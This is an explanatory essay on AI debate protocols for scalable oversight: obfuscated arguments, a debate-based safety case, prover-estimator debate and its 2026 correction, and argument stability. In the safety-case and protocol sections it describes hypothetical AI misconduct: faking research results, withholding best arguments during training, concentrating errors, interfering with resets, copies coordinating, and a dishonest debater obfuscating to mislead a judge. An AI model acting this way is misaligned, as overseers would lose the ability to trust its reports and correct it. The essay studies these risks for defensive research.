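This works in general only if Bob can create questions of the right kind along with their answers, and Alice can't distinguish them from the questions that arise in real debates. If she could tell them apart, she could admit ignorance about the planted questions and still claim knowledge about the real ones.

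The first requirement fails for some problems that involve cryptographic hash functions. An example is the question of whether something can be added to a given text to make the hash of the combined text all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed addition quickly. But to plant such a question, Bob would need a text and an addition that together hash to all zeros, and good hash functions are designed to make even one such pair infeasible to find.

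A small change to the question makes planting easy. If it asks for an addition that produces a given string of bits, Bob can choose the addition first, compute the hash and use it as the target. Without knowing his choice, Alice can't feasibly distinguish this target from a random one. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that planting works when the person setting the question has enough freedom to choose what the solution must produce.

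They also considered requiring that every kind of question be as common as its opposite. Bob could then pick a possible solution at random. If it passes the test in the question, he asks the question as it stands, and if it fails, he asks for something that fails the test. Either way, he knows an answer. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. It is easy to find out whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points. The opposite question asks for a route that is longer than that and visits no point twice. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an honest debater could not be expected to answer it.

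A reader raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy of Alice could say "I don't know" to every planted question, even if it can't distinguish them from real ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that this would count against Alice only if the planted and real questions were known to be about equally hard. They could not find a useful way to formalise this condition, and admitted that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through".

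In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the false claim among Alice's claims, but estimates how likely each one is to be true. They acknowledge that the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones if small errors in the parts could overturn the conclusion.

### How common are they?

Obfuscated arguments may be rare outside number theory. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that Alice has to spread the possible error over many claims. This is easy with factors, since one interval looks much like another, but elsewhere it may often be difficult in ways that people can recognize. The reader's example was a model that has learned to translate a language from text in that language alone. The model might be unable to justify a translation step by step, but a false translation would probably soon contradict itself.

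Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that mild forms of the problem are common. If someone asks for the best holiday under $1,000, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that a longer search would probably turn up something better. Bob can usually win such a debate if he gets more computing time. Factoring is different because the gap between having no idea where the factor is and finding it is huge, so a little more time makes almost no difference. Brown-Cohen and Irving would like to show that such gaps occur only in problems with special structure that a debate protocol could exploit.

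Barnes has also become less certain. In 2025 she thought it plausible that her recipe does not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. She also thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, but she still did not regard the problem as solved.

If obfuscated arguments are recognizable, the honest debater could make the obfuscation the subject of the debate. A reader of *Debate update* suggested this in 2020, and Barnes and Christiano agreed that it was the obvious next step. They worried that an expert's suspicions might come from having solved many similar problems, and that the expert could not justify those suspicions to a judge who had solved none.

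Experiments with language models could help to settle this, but none published by December 2026 appears to have tested it directly. Buhl and colleagues called obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of a full evaluation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described avoiding them as an area of active research. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asks researchers to build a set of questions on which a dishonest model could successfully use obfuscated arguments.

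In the closest experiment, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models with one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The prover often broke claims into parts that had little to do with them, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and their debates were too short for serious obfuscation to arise. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, addresses a different question, whether debate makes models less likely to fool a judge, using competition mathematics.

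The tests of how well models locate false steps do not settle the question either, because they used ordinary mistakes in written work. A direct test would need questions whose answers the debaters know, and false arguments that one model designed to make the error hard to find. It could measure how often an equally capable opponent finds the false claim, compared with guessing, and whether the judge can tell these arguments from honest ones of the same length.

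## The view that the theorems settle only a small part of the case for debate

If a protocol ensured that obfuscated arguments never win, a theorem could guarantee that an honest debater with limited computing power has a winning strategy. It would not show that training finds this strategy, that the judge's opinions are right, or that the model stays honest once people rely on it. Some researchers, including several who helped prove the theorems, think these questions make up most of the case for debate.

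### What the first theorem left out

Irving and colleagues called their 2018 complexity results "analogies only" because they did not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. They drew a more modest conclusion from the theorem, that a weak judge can, in principle, reward right answers to questions far beyond its own abilities. The judge's weakness therefore need not limit what the models learn.

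The theorem assumes that the judge has limited time but never makes a mistake, and that the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues saw several ways for debate to fail when neither assumption holds. Training might cycle. If both debaters learn to be honest, they may forget how to refute lies because there are none to refute, and one can then go back to lying and win for a while. Programs that had mastered Go through self-play gave some hope, but they knew of no theory explaining why such training should settle on the best strategy. Training would also stop short of perfect play. They hoped that nearly perfect debaters would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading the judge, but admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

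They also worried about concepts that the judge does not understand. Sometimes this does no harm. If both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint, a judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that there is only one free functor. But people often reason with concepts that nobody has reduced to rules, which leaves the judge no rule to apply.

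Weighing evidence raises a similar difficulty, because a debate follows one line of argument and many judgments depend on several. Alice can summarize the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. This works when the parts combine by addition, as the prime counts did. Irving and colleagues were not sure that it works in general.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, sketched one for a model trained through debate. The details are hypothetical, but they show how much of a safety case a theorem could supply.

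In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model as a researcher, inside a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question that would take a person one or two weeks. The model works on it for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues' argument that it will not do so rests on four claims:

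1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low when the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The table breaks these claims into parts. The "full evaluation" works through every branch of the tree of points and counterpoints, with a simulated human judge at the end of each. Debate aims to get the same answers from a single branch.

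| Claim | What a developer must show | Evidence needed | State of the evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models with realistic computing power can play this well | A proof | Unclear for the newest protocol |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Shrinking gains from further training, sensible outputs | Developers could observe this |
| 1 | It has settled on the best play | A guarantee that the model is not holding back | Nobody knows how to get one |
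| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full evaluation | A proof | Hopes rest on prover-estimator debate |
| 2 | The full evaluation gives true answers | Theoretical arguments, trial debates, tests of the simulated judge | One of the hardest parts |
| 2 | Small errors do not change those answers | Unknown | None |
| 3 | The error rate does not drift | Continued training during use | Straightforward if a few errors are tolerable |
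| 4 | A few errors do little harm | Analysis of possible attacks | Plausible in this setting |

Only two of the eight parts require a theorem about the protocol. Irving makes the same distinction in a comment, separating whether the full evaluation would be safe from whether debate training reproduces it. Systematic human bias can make the full evaluation unsafe, and a protocol that faithfully reproduces the evaluation also reproduces its mistakes.

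The full evaluation can go wrong even if the judges are unbiased. Alice might use a word in different senses in different branches, as with "the iceberg". Each judge sees a single branch and finds nothing wrong with it. Cross-examination exposes this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

There is little theoretical support for the claim that training finds the best play. Buhl and colleagues point out that fast algorithms exist for a related kind of game in which one player commits to a strategy first. But those algorithms apply when every strategy can be listed in a table, and debate has too many strategies for that. Buhl and colleagues think the most likely reason for training to settle on something worse is exploration hacking, where a debater withholds its best arguments during training, though they call this "mostly a hunch". One test they suggest is to freeze Alice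 and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, she probably was not holding back. In the online version of the sketch, Buhl and colleagues add that they strongly expect developers to need new techniques for looking inside the model.

The third claim relies on continued training. The developers use debate to judge everything the model does in use, and regularly retrain it on the results. A model that has only pretended to be honest then faces the same pressure as before. Retraining doesn't help if one bad action can cause a disaster before the next update, so Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to uses where serious harm requires many bad actions.

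An example shows what the fourth claim requires. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the model takes 1,000 actions per run, of which 0.1% are bad on average. If errors are independent, ten or more will occur in roughly one run in ten million. But a scheming model could keep the same average while concentrating its errors, taking ten bad actions in one run out of every ten and none in the rest. The developers must therefore either rule out coordination between actions or make the error rate much lower. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to coordinate across runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that the model might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate because they reason alike.

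Their own verdict was that the argument is "not that strong with current techniques".

### Can enough small steps settle any question?

Anyone who expects debate to work no matter how capable the models become has to assume that people could settle any question the models can, given enough time and enough small steps. Critics doubt this because people with the same evidence argue for years without agreeing, and experts often fail to explain a concept to an intelligent layperson. The gap between two people is also small compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligent model.

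Brown-Cohen and Irving answer the strongest form of this objection in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* with the extended Church-Turing thesis, though they accept that there may be too many small steps to write out. Defenders of debate also doubt that human arguments are a good guide to debate between models. Even a dispute that lasts for years covers a tiny part of the tree that a debate can draw on. People who argue usually want the other side to understand their whole position, while a debate only needs the judge to decide the small point where it ends. In the contract debate, the lawyer could rule on one passage without understanding the other 4,999. Defenders also hope to keep the gap between judge and debaters small by using each trustworthy model to help train the next. That plan depends on abilities growing smoothly, but a small change to a model can sometimes cause a large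 jump.

This reply is persuasive for disagreements that come from too little time or too much material, but it does not help when people disagree about the smallest questions. If two lawyers read the same passage and still differ over whether it says what the client intended, they count as two different oracles in the theorems. A debate before either lawyer leads to the conclusion that lawyer's opinions support, so the two debates may reach opposite conclusions. Buhl and colleagues avoid many such cases by excluding questions that involve value judgments.

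Debaters could also admit that a question is too hard, and Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who does so and can defend the claim. Suppose the question is who would win a board game with perfect play, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will go on too long to tell. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her, and otherwise her admission stands. People would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice if she answered a question she should have called too hard and Bob could not prove that it was.

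### What the theorists say in 2026

In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded on June 29, Irving considered whether anyone could prove that scalable oversight would work, even in a toy mathematical model of an AI system with a stock of superhuman heuristics. Scalable oversight covers methods, including debate, that use models to help supervise models. "Currently you absolutely cannot do that," he said, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript. He also said that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments, a year after he helped to design prover-estimator debate. The 2025 theorems are consistent with his view, because they hold only under assumptions that superhuman heuristics may violate. If he had to bet on what will eventually work, he would choose a combination of scalable oversight with research on how models learn and on the personalities they acquire in training.

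Resolution, his new organisation, set similar limits when it launched. For some simpler learning algorithms, theorists can prove that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training. No such proof exists for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to look for one. It wants to prove theorems that assume training behaves well and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Its founders expect their proofs to be "toy", and say that debate would be useless if practical training could not reach the safe strategies.

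The Alignment Project, which funds outside research for AISI, lists open problems in the theory itself:

- The proof that a good estimator exists for prover-estimator debate uses an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.
- The prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which part of its argument to pursue.
- The theorems sometimes assume independent pieces of evidence. A model could offer many that look independent but come from one source.
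- If a question has no perfect answer, the theorems guarantee nothing, and the debate could produce any answer at all. AISI would like a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that debate would at least return the model's best guess.
- If several answers are equally good, a model can choose the one that serves a hidden aim. Requiring the answer to have a particular hash would seem to remove this freedom, but the model could keep rewording its favourite answer until the hash came out right.

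The problem of equally good answers would remain even if every debate ended with a correct answer. A research paper can contain only true statements and still lead its readers to a bad decision.

### What a proof is good for

Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that debate protocols will one day play the part in AI training that cryptographic protocols play in computer security. Cryptographers prove that breaking a system would require solving a problem they have good reason to think infeasible, such as factoring a very large number, so they don't need to try every possible attack. The designers of debate protocols want similar guarantees, under assumptions that are just as clear and also match how real models behave.

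Debate is still far from meeting the conditions that hold in cryptography. There, an honest computer runs a program its designers wrote, whereas training has to find the honest debater's program. The cryptographic verifier is also a program, while a human judge has no exact description.

Theorists reply that a proof can help people choose between training games long before it guarantees safety. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice reports the result of a simulation in which a price rises or falls by a dollar each day with equal probability. She says that it rose 100 days in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but a rise on any particular day is plausible, so Bob has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues saw that their protocol failed here and left it to others to fix.

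Doubly-efficient debate fixes the same weakness for judges whose answers vary at random. Alice states only how likely each answer is, and she and Bob then draw the answer jointly. For example, they could each choose a number from 0 to 99 without seeing the other's and use the last two digits of the sum. If Alice said that "yes" is 70% likely, a result below 70 means "yes". Neither can control the draw, and Bob can challenge a probability he thinks is wrong. Researchers could discover that the older method fails, and why joint draws are better, without training a model.

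Irving thinks such evidence matters most for models that surpass people, because trial and error may not be possible. Developers can try again if a training method produces a weak model, but not if it produces a powerful one that seizes control. Experiments on weaker models may not reveal the problem, since people can still supervise those models. He therefore wants to give AI companies paired results, which show that one algorithm overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not. Resolution's slogan is that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A practical reason for this emphasis is that AI systems are good at proving theorems, and a proof is easier to check than a judgment about which experiment to trust.

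On this view, proofs of failure count as progress. Irving points out that some of the best-known results in complexity theory are obstacles, including the proof that relativising techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP. Resolution likewise says in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (August 2026) that the money is meant to produce either progress towards alignment or evidence of why it is hard.

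A proof that a debate protocol fails can also assume less about training than a proof that it succeeds. Training may never reach the perfect play under which honesty is proved to win. But if lying wins under perfect play, better training brings the models closer to lying, even if they never play perfectly. Most of the known failures, however, are worst cases, such as random oracles and the factors of RSA-2048, so they give little indication of how often a protocol would fail on ordinary questions.

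## Whether real arguments survive small errors in their parts

One bad passage can ruin a contract, but a finding supported by two thirds of 99 studies can lose several of them and still have a majority. The newest debate protocols can check the finding efficiently, but not the contract. Their usefulness therefore depends on how many important arguments can, like the finding, survive a few errors in their parts.

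The first of these protocols was the prover-estimator debate of 2025. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in it. In October, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments.

### Betting on Bob's mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, Alice bets on whether Bob's probability estimates for her subclaims are too high or too low, and she chooses which subclaim to pursue. The debate below has three rounds of splitting, and the stakes quadruple each time.

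1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw that neither of them controls comes out "yes" with that probability. Alice gets 1/256 of a point if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
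3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and how the truth of one affects the others. Random draws based on his estimates settle every subclaim, and the rule combines the results into a verdict on the claim.
4. The verdict settles Alice's bet. If Bob gave the claim 70% and she bet that this was too low, she gains 0.3 of the stake when the verdict is "true" and loses 0.7 of it when the verdict is "false". The stake is 1/64 of a point.
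5. Alice picks one subclaim to be the claim for the next round. The stake rises to 1/16 of a point, and to 1/4 in the round after that.
6. After the third split, the judge answers the one question that remains. This settles a last bet, with a stake of one point.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Until the last step, her bets only test whether his estimates for the parts agree with his earlier estimate for the whole.

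### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice submits a program with ten modules and says it works. A failed test run shows both debaters that one module has a bug, but not which one. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which module has the bug, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Now he can say that the program has no chance of working, which takes away Alice's opening reward. He gives each module a 90% chance of being sound and adds that exactly one is faulty. Every draw from these estimates contains one faulty module, so the verdict is always that the program fails. This matches his initial claim, so Alice can't gain from the first bet.

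Alice then picks module 4, which the judge can test directly. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 of the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 of it one time in ten, so she averages zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. If the modules were too large for the judge to test, Bob could divide his doubt again, giving each of module 4's ten parts a 1% chance of containing the bug, and Alice would still gain nothing on average from her false claim.

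Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't make more than a tiny average profit by betting against them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates always exist. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of true and false subclaims equally likely. If Alice has a profitable way to bet against him, they use her bets to determine in which direction he is wrong and adjust his estimates accordingly. Each adjustment brings him measurably closer to the truth, so a limited number is enough. Because every adjustment requires the true answers, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find him.

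The argument fails if Alice knows where the bug is. She could then pick the faulty module, bet that 90% was too high, and win 0.9 of the stake. A reader asked about this case in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or her context. If Alice is a stronger model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

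### What a correct answer is worth

Theorem 6.1, in the corrected version of July 2026, has two parts. Let q be the number of subclaims in each split, d the number of splits, n the length of the question in bits, and η a small tolerance. Let ρ measure how much errors can grow from the subclaims to the claim.

- Completeness: an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however powerful. This holds for questions where she can answer every subclaim and every split has stability ρ or lower.
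- Soundness: for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to her proportion of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus η. His size is at most proportional to q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η², counted in steps that may each consult Alice's own strategy.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, the payoff gap between a correct and an incorrect answer is 1/4⁴, or 1/256 of a point. An Alice who always answers correctly can guarantee herself at least 1/256, while the right Bob can limit an Alice who always lies to at most η. For training to detect the difference, the tolerance η must be well below 1/256, so the factor 1/η² in Bob's compute is greater than 65,536.

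The number of subclaims matters far more. The factor q·2³ᑫ is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, because the proof covers every possible combination of answers. If a claim is split into 99 studies, the factor has 92 digits. Prover-estimator debate could still work with 99 studies, but the theorem gives no useful limit on the computing power Bob would need.

Stakes grow each round to protect an honest Alice from a lying Bob. Suppose Alice's answer is correct and Bob puts its probability at zero, which saves him 1/256 of a point. If he then estimates the subclaims accurately, those estimates contradict his first one and he loses 1/64. He can avoid that loss by distorting the new estimates, but with ρ = 4 at least one of them must be off by 1/4. To keep up the lie, he needs an error of at least 1/16 in the following round and 1/64 in the one after that. The judge then exposes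 the last error at a stake of a full point, so Bob again loses 1/64. Whenever he stops lying, he loses at least four times what he saved.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win this way, but Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not the argument for it is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. If Alice's only argument for a true claim is unstable, the theorem does not guarantee that she will be rewarded.

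### The error in the 2025 preprint

The 2025 preprint defined stability using only small errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given how the earlier draws came out. But Alice picks a single subclaim, and a Bob who coordinates his errors can make each subclaim's marginal (overall) probability look nearly right while the conclusion is much further off.

Suppose all the studies in the opening example are sound, so that 66 of the 99 support the conclusion. The conclusion fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are false, leaving 49. If Bob gives each of the 66 an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least 17 are false is far below one in a quadrillion. He could instead say that there is a 3.9% chance that exactly 17 of them, chosen at random, are false, and that otherwise all 66 are true. Each study then still has a 1% chance of being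 false, but the conclusion has a 3.9% chance of failing.

The second plan involves large errors in the conditional probabilities. Once one study turns out to be false, Bob puts the chance that any other is false at about 25%. The preprint's definition did not cover such plans, so an argument could count as stable even though Bob could overturn it while giving Alice little to bet on.

In the July 2026 version, an argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the marginal probabilities change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. The preprint's main theorem had required ρ to be 1/2, so errors had to shrink at every level. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever changing the answers could change the conclusion. Errors may therefore grow as they move up the levels, but the payoff for a correct answer falls as ρ rises.

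### Choosing which study to check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the corrected definition is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many entries of a list a program must read. Li and colleagues base their protocol on this measure and use no bets or probability estimates. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses immediately if applying the agreed rule to her answers does not give the answer she claimed. Bob then computes ρ, and Alice loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with suitable probabilities, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

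To compute ρ, he considers every sensitive block, which is a set of Alice's answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were wrong. In the example with 66 supporting studies, each sensitive block contains at least 17 of the studies. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to either of two linear programs, which are problems of finding the largest or smallest total under simple constraints. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing blocks and hitting blocks.

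- Packing: give weights to the sensitive blocks and make their total as large as possible, without any study belonging to blocks that weigh more than 1 in all. If every group of 17 supporting studies gets the same weight, each study belongs to 17/66 of the groups, so the total can reach 66/17.
- Hitting: give weights to the studies and make their total as small as possible, while every sensitive block weighs at least 1. A weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 supporting studies achieves this, and the total is again 66/17.

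A general theorem about linear programs guarantees that the two answers always agree. Here ρ is about 3.9. Li and colleagues round the margin to a sixth of the studies, which gives exactly 4.

Bob picks each study with probability proportional to its weight in the hitting problem, so here he picks each of the 66 with equal probability. If the conclusion is false, the studies that Alice lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a study she lied about with probability at least 1/ρ.

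Alice then has to defend that false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the judge faces a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 in each of three rounds, the judge has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, and 293 independent debates catch it with at least 99% probability. A true claim with a stable argument survives every debate if Alice answers honestly.

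The table shows how much the effect of small errors depends on the argument. In each row, every claim splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, which gives 970,299 questions at the bottom.

| Alice's position at each level | False answers needed to reverse it | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree, and the majority decides | 17 | About 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
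| 50 of 99 studies agree, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
| All 99 steps hold, and the conclusion needs every one | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

In the last row, the judge would do better to answer every question once. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's work to a single question, as Li and colleagues note, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. In Li and colleagues' own protocol, Alice answers only 297 questions per debate.

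The value of ρ depends on both the rule and Alice's answers. Suppose she says that an argument with 99 necessary steps fails, and that step 40 is the false one. The only way to reverse her conclusion is to show that step 40 is true, so ρ is 1 and Bob always checks that step. In this protocol, checking an argument that a long deduction is wrong therefore takes little work, even though checking an argument that it is right can take a great deal.

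### Guarantees for every Alice or for one

The proof for prover-estimator debate fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs a strategy for Bob that can withstand it, so Bob may need a different strategy if Alice changes hers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou trained their small models this way, updating the estimator five times for each update to the prover, but the models still settled on uninformative play.

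Li and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it works whatever the other side does. Bob can use the same sampling rule against every Alice, and he doesn't need to know whether any of her answers is true. In a single debate, though, a Bob who recognized the false study would do better to go straight to it. The sampling rule is dominant only in the sense that it leads to the right verdict over enough repetitions.

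Li and colleagues' guarantee also covers each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate limits Alice's average payoff over many questions, so she could still profit from lying on a few. They also expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical and does not test this.

Bob's rule is easy to compute for a majority vote because all the supporting studies are alike. A complicated rule for combining 99 parts could have a huge number of sensitive blocks, each of which adds a constraint to the linear program. The protocol must therefore combine answers in a way simple enough for Bob to analyse.

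### Why a better protocol would need more than questions

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same tree of subclaims. Their proof treats the judge and an honest Bob as one checker who can see the entire tree and ask about any bottom questions in any order.

Suppose ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels and the checker asks ten questions. However the checker distributes them, changing some set of bottom answers would reverse the conclusion, and the checker has at most a 10 in 64 chance of asking about any answer in that set. If a second judge differed from the first on exactly those answers, the checker would see the same conversation at least 54 times in 64 and could not tell the two judges apart.

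The checker needs at least 63 questions to be right 99% of the time with either judge. Sampling takes 293 debates with one question each, which is less than five times as many questions as the best possible method needs. Both question counts grow in proportion to ρᵈ.

This growth was already familiar from query complexity. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) studies checkers that read random entries of a list and reject it if they find a discrepancy. It examines how the number of entries they must read changes when one rule's output becomes another's input. Li and colleagues' theorem extends the result to checkers who can choose each question based on earlier answers and talk to Alice.

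The theorem requires the bottom questions to all be different, since one answer would otherwise settle many of them. It also counts Bob's predictions of the judge as questions, so it does not contradict doubly-efficient debate.

The only way around this limit is to know more about the judge than one can learn by asking questions. The algebra behind IP = PSPACE uses this kind of knowledge, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment. They leave open whether weaker knowledge would help. One candidate is experience that lets Bob recognize a suspicious study without checking everything it relies on. The proof of the limit doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the judge's opinions on any set of questions can change without affecting anything else Bob knows.

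### Which arguments are stable

Li and colleagues defend stability as a natural requirement wherever people have to make fuzzy judgments, much as Chen and colleagues defend robustness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in many meta-analyses, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the pooled result changes.

Evidence from medicine only partially supports this comparison. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* examined 4,095 meta-analyses that included trials later retracted. The median proportion of retracted trials was 16.7%, almost exactly the margin that would reverse a two-thirds majority. Most of these meta-analyses contained one retracted trial, so the typical case was probably one retracted trial in about six.

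Removing bad studies from a meta-analysis sometimes changes the result. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites a reanalysis of 22 meta-analyses in which removing the data from a retracted publication changed the results of more than half. In a larger sample, removing such data made no significant difference. One meta-analysis found that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19, but that finding disappeared when researchers excluded two publications.

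A result that one bad study can overturn may still be easy to check. Suppose four of six trials support a treatment and a majority requires four. A single false trial among those four would reverse the conclusion, but Bob has only four trials to choose from, so ρ is 4. ρ is about the same when 66 of 99 studies support the treatment. A small ρ means that Bob has a good chance of finding a decisive error, and ρ is small in small meta-analyses because they have few parts.

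Medical researchers have a related measure, the fragility index. *Fragility Index of Recently Published Meta-Analyses in Pediatric Urology* defines it as the smallest number of changes to patients' recorded outcomes that would make a statistically significant pooled result non-significant, or a non-significant one significant. *Meta-analyses in paediatric surgery are often fragile* applied such an index to meta-analyses published between 2010 and 2019 and found that they were often fragile.

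A debate can need a lot of resources when changing a few patients' outcomes would reverse the result, even if the studies form a stable majority. Suppose a pooled result covers 1,000 patients and would reverse if any five outcomes changed. If Alice splits the claim into patients, ρ is 200. Splitting it into a few trials may lower ρ to 4, but the debate then has to establish that a particular trial is sound, which may depend on every one of its records being accurate.

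Long deductions are unstable however Alice splits them. If an argument has 1,024 steps that must all be right, she can halve it ten times. Each halving has a ρ of only 2, because both halves must hold. Over ten rounds these factors multiply to 1,024, so Bob is no more likely to find a single false step than if he had picked a step at random. In prover-estimator debate, the reward for being right would be 1/2,048 of a point.

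The 2025 preprint proposed to fix this with redundancy, by having Alice replace each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace this method back to von Neumann. It makes the argument stable when errors in the conditional probabilities are small, because several pieces of evidence are then unlikely to fail together. It does not work under the corrected definition, which allows a debater to coordinate errors. If each step has three pieces of evidence, Alice needs to falsify only two of them for a single step. If 99 steps must all hold, Bob finds one of the two with probability 2/297, so ρ rises from 99 to about 149.

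Code with one fatal line has the same problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply many tests, so that the program probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them. A vote among the tests is stable, but the theorems also require the agreed rule to give the right answer whenever the subclaims are answered correctly. If 98 tests pass and the fatal line affects only an input that none of them covers, the vote gives the wrong answer, and Bob could confirm every test without finding the bug.

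Many real tasks mix the two kinds of argument. Li and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that carries out a social science project. Whether a statistical assumption is reasonable may depend on what most of the literature supports, which would make the argument for it stable. But they also mention an unstated rule that the agent must not calculate results for hundreds of subgroups and then report the most surprising one. A single violation can ruin a paper whose other steps are all sound.

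### Does this answer obfuscation?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's June 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the debate safety case, asked why Barnes was not more persuaded, since the protocol stops a dishonest debater from gaining by obfuscation and leaves a difficulty only with honest arguments. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way. A judge can avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then lose many honest arguments too. She wanted a protocol that could tell the honest arguments from the obfuscated ones, and said that prover-estimator debate did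 not solve the examples in her original post.

Her test is whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. They could find an error in the arithmetic of a primality test, but they could not find which interval contains a hidden factor. Both arguments are long and require every part to be true, so ρ is high for both. Neither new protocol rewards Alice for making an argument in which Bob would easily have noticed a mistake.

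Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that any proof that needs all its steps is one, because the preprint required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. The 2026 correction relaxes this requirement, so such a proof is no longer excluded outright, but the reward for it shrinks with each added step. Barnes also saw a trade-off between stability and compactness, since what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest.

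Irving added that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Otherwise, she could use the algebra from interactive proofs to produce any amount of supporting evidence, by extending a problem to a finite field and citing its values at random points. Those values would all be relevant to the answer, but she might have no feasible way to compute them.

Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof hidden from the judge and argue about whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. The dishonest side may present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest side can't win by finding a false step. It has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that choice would look like.

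## What happens to the guarantees when the judge is wrong

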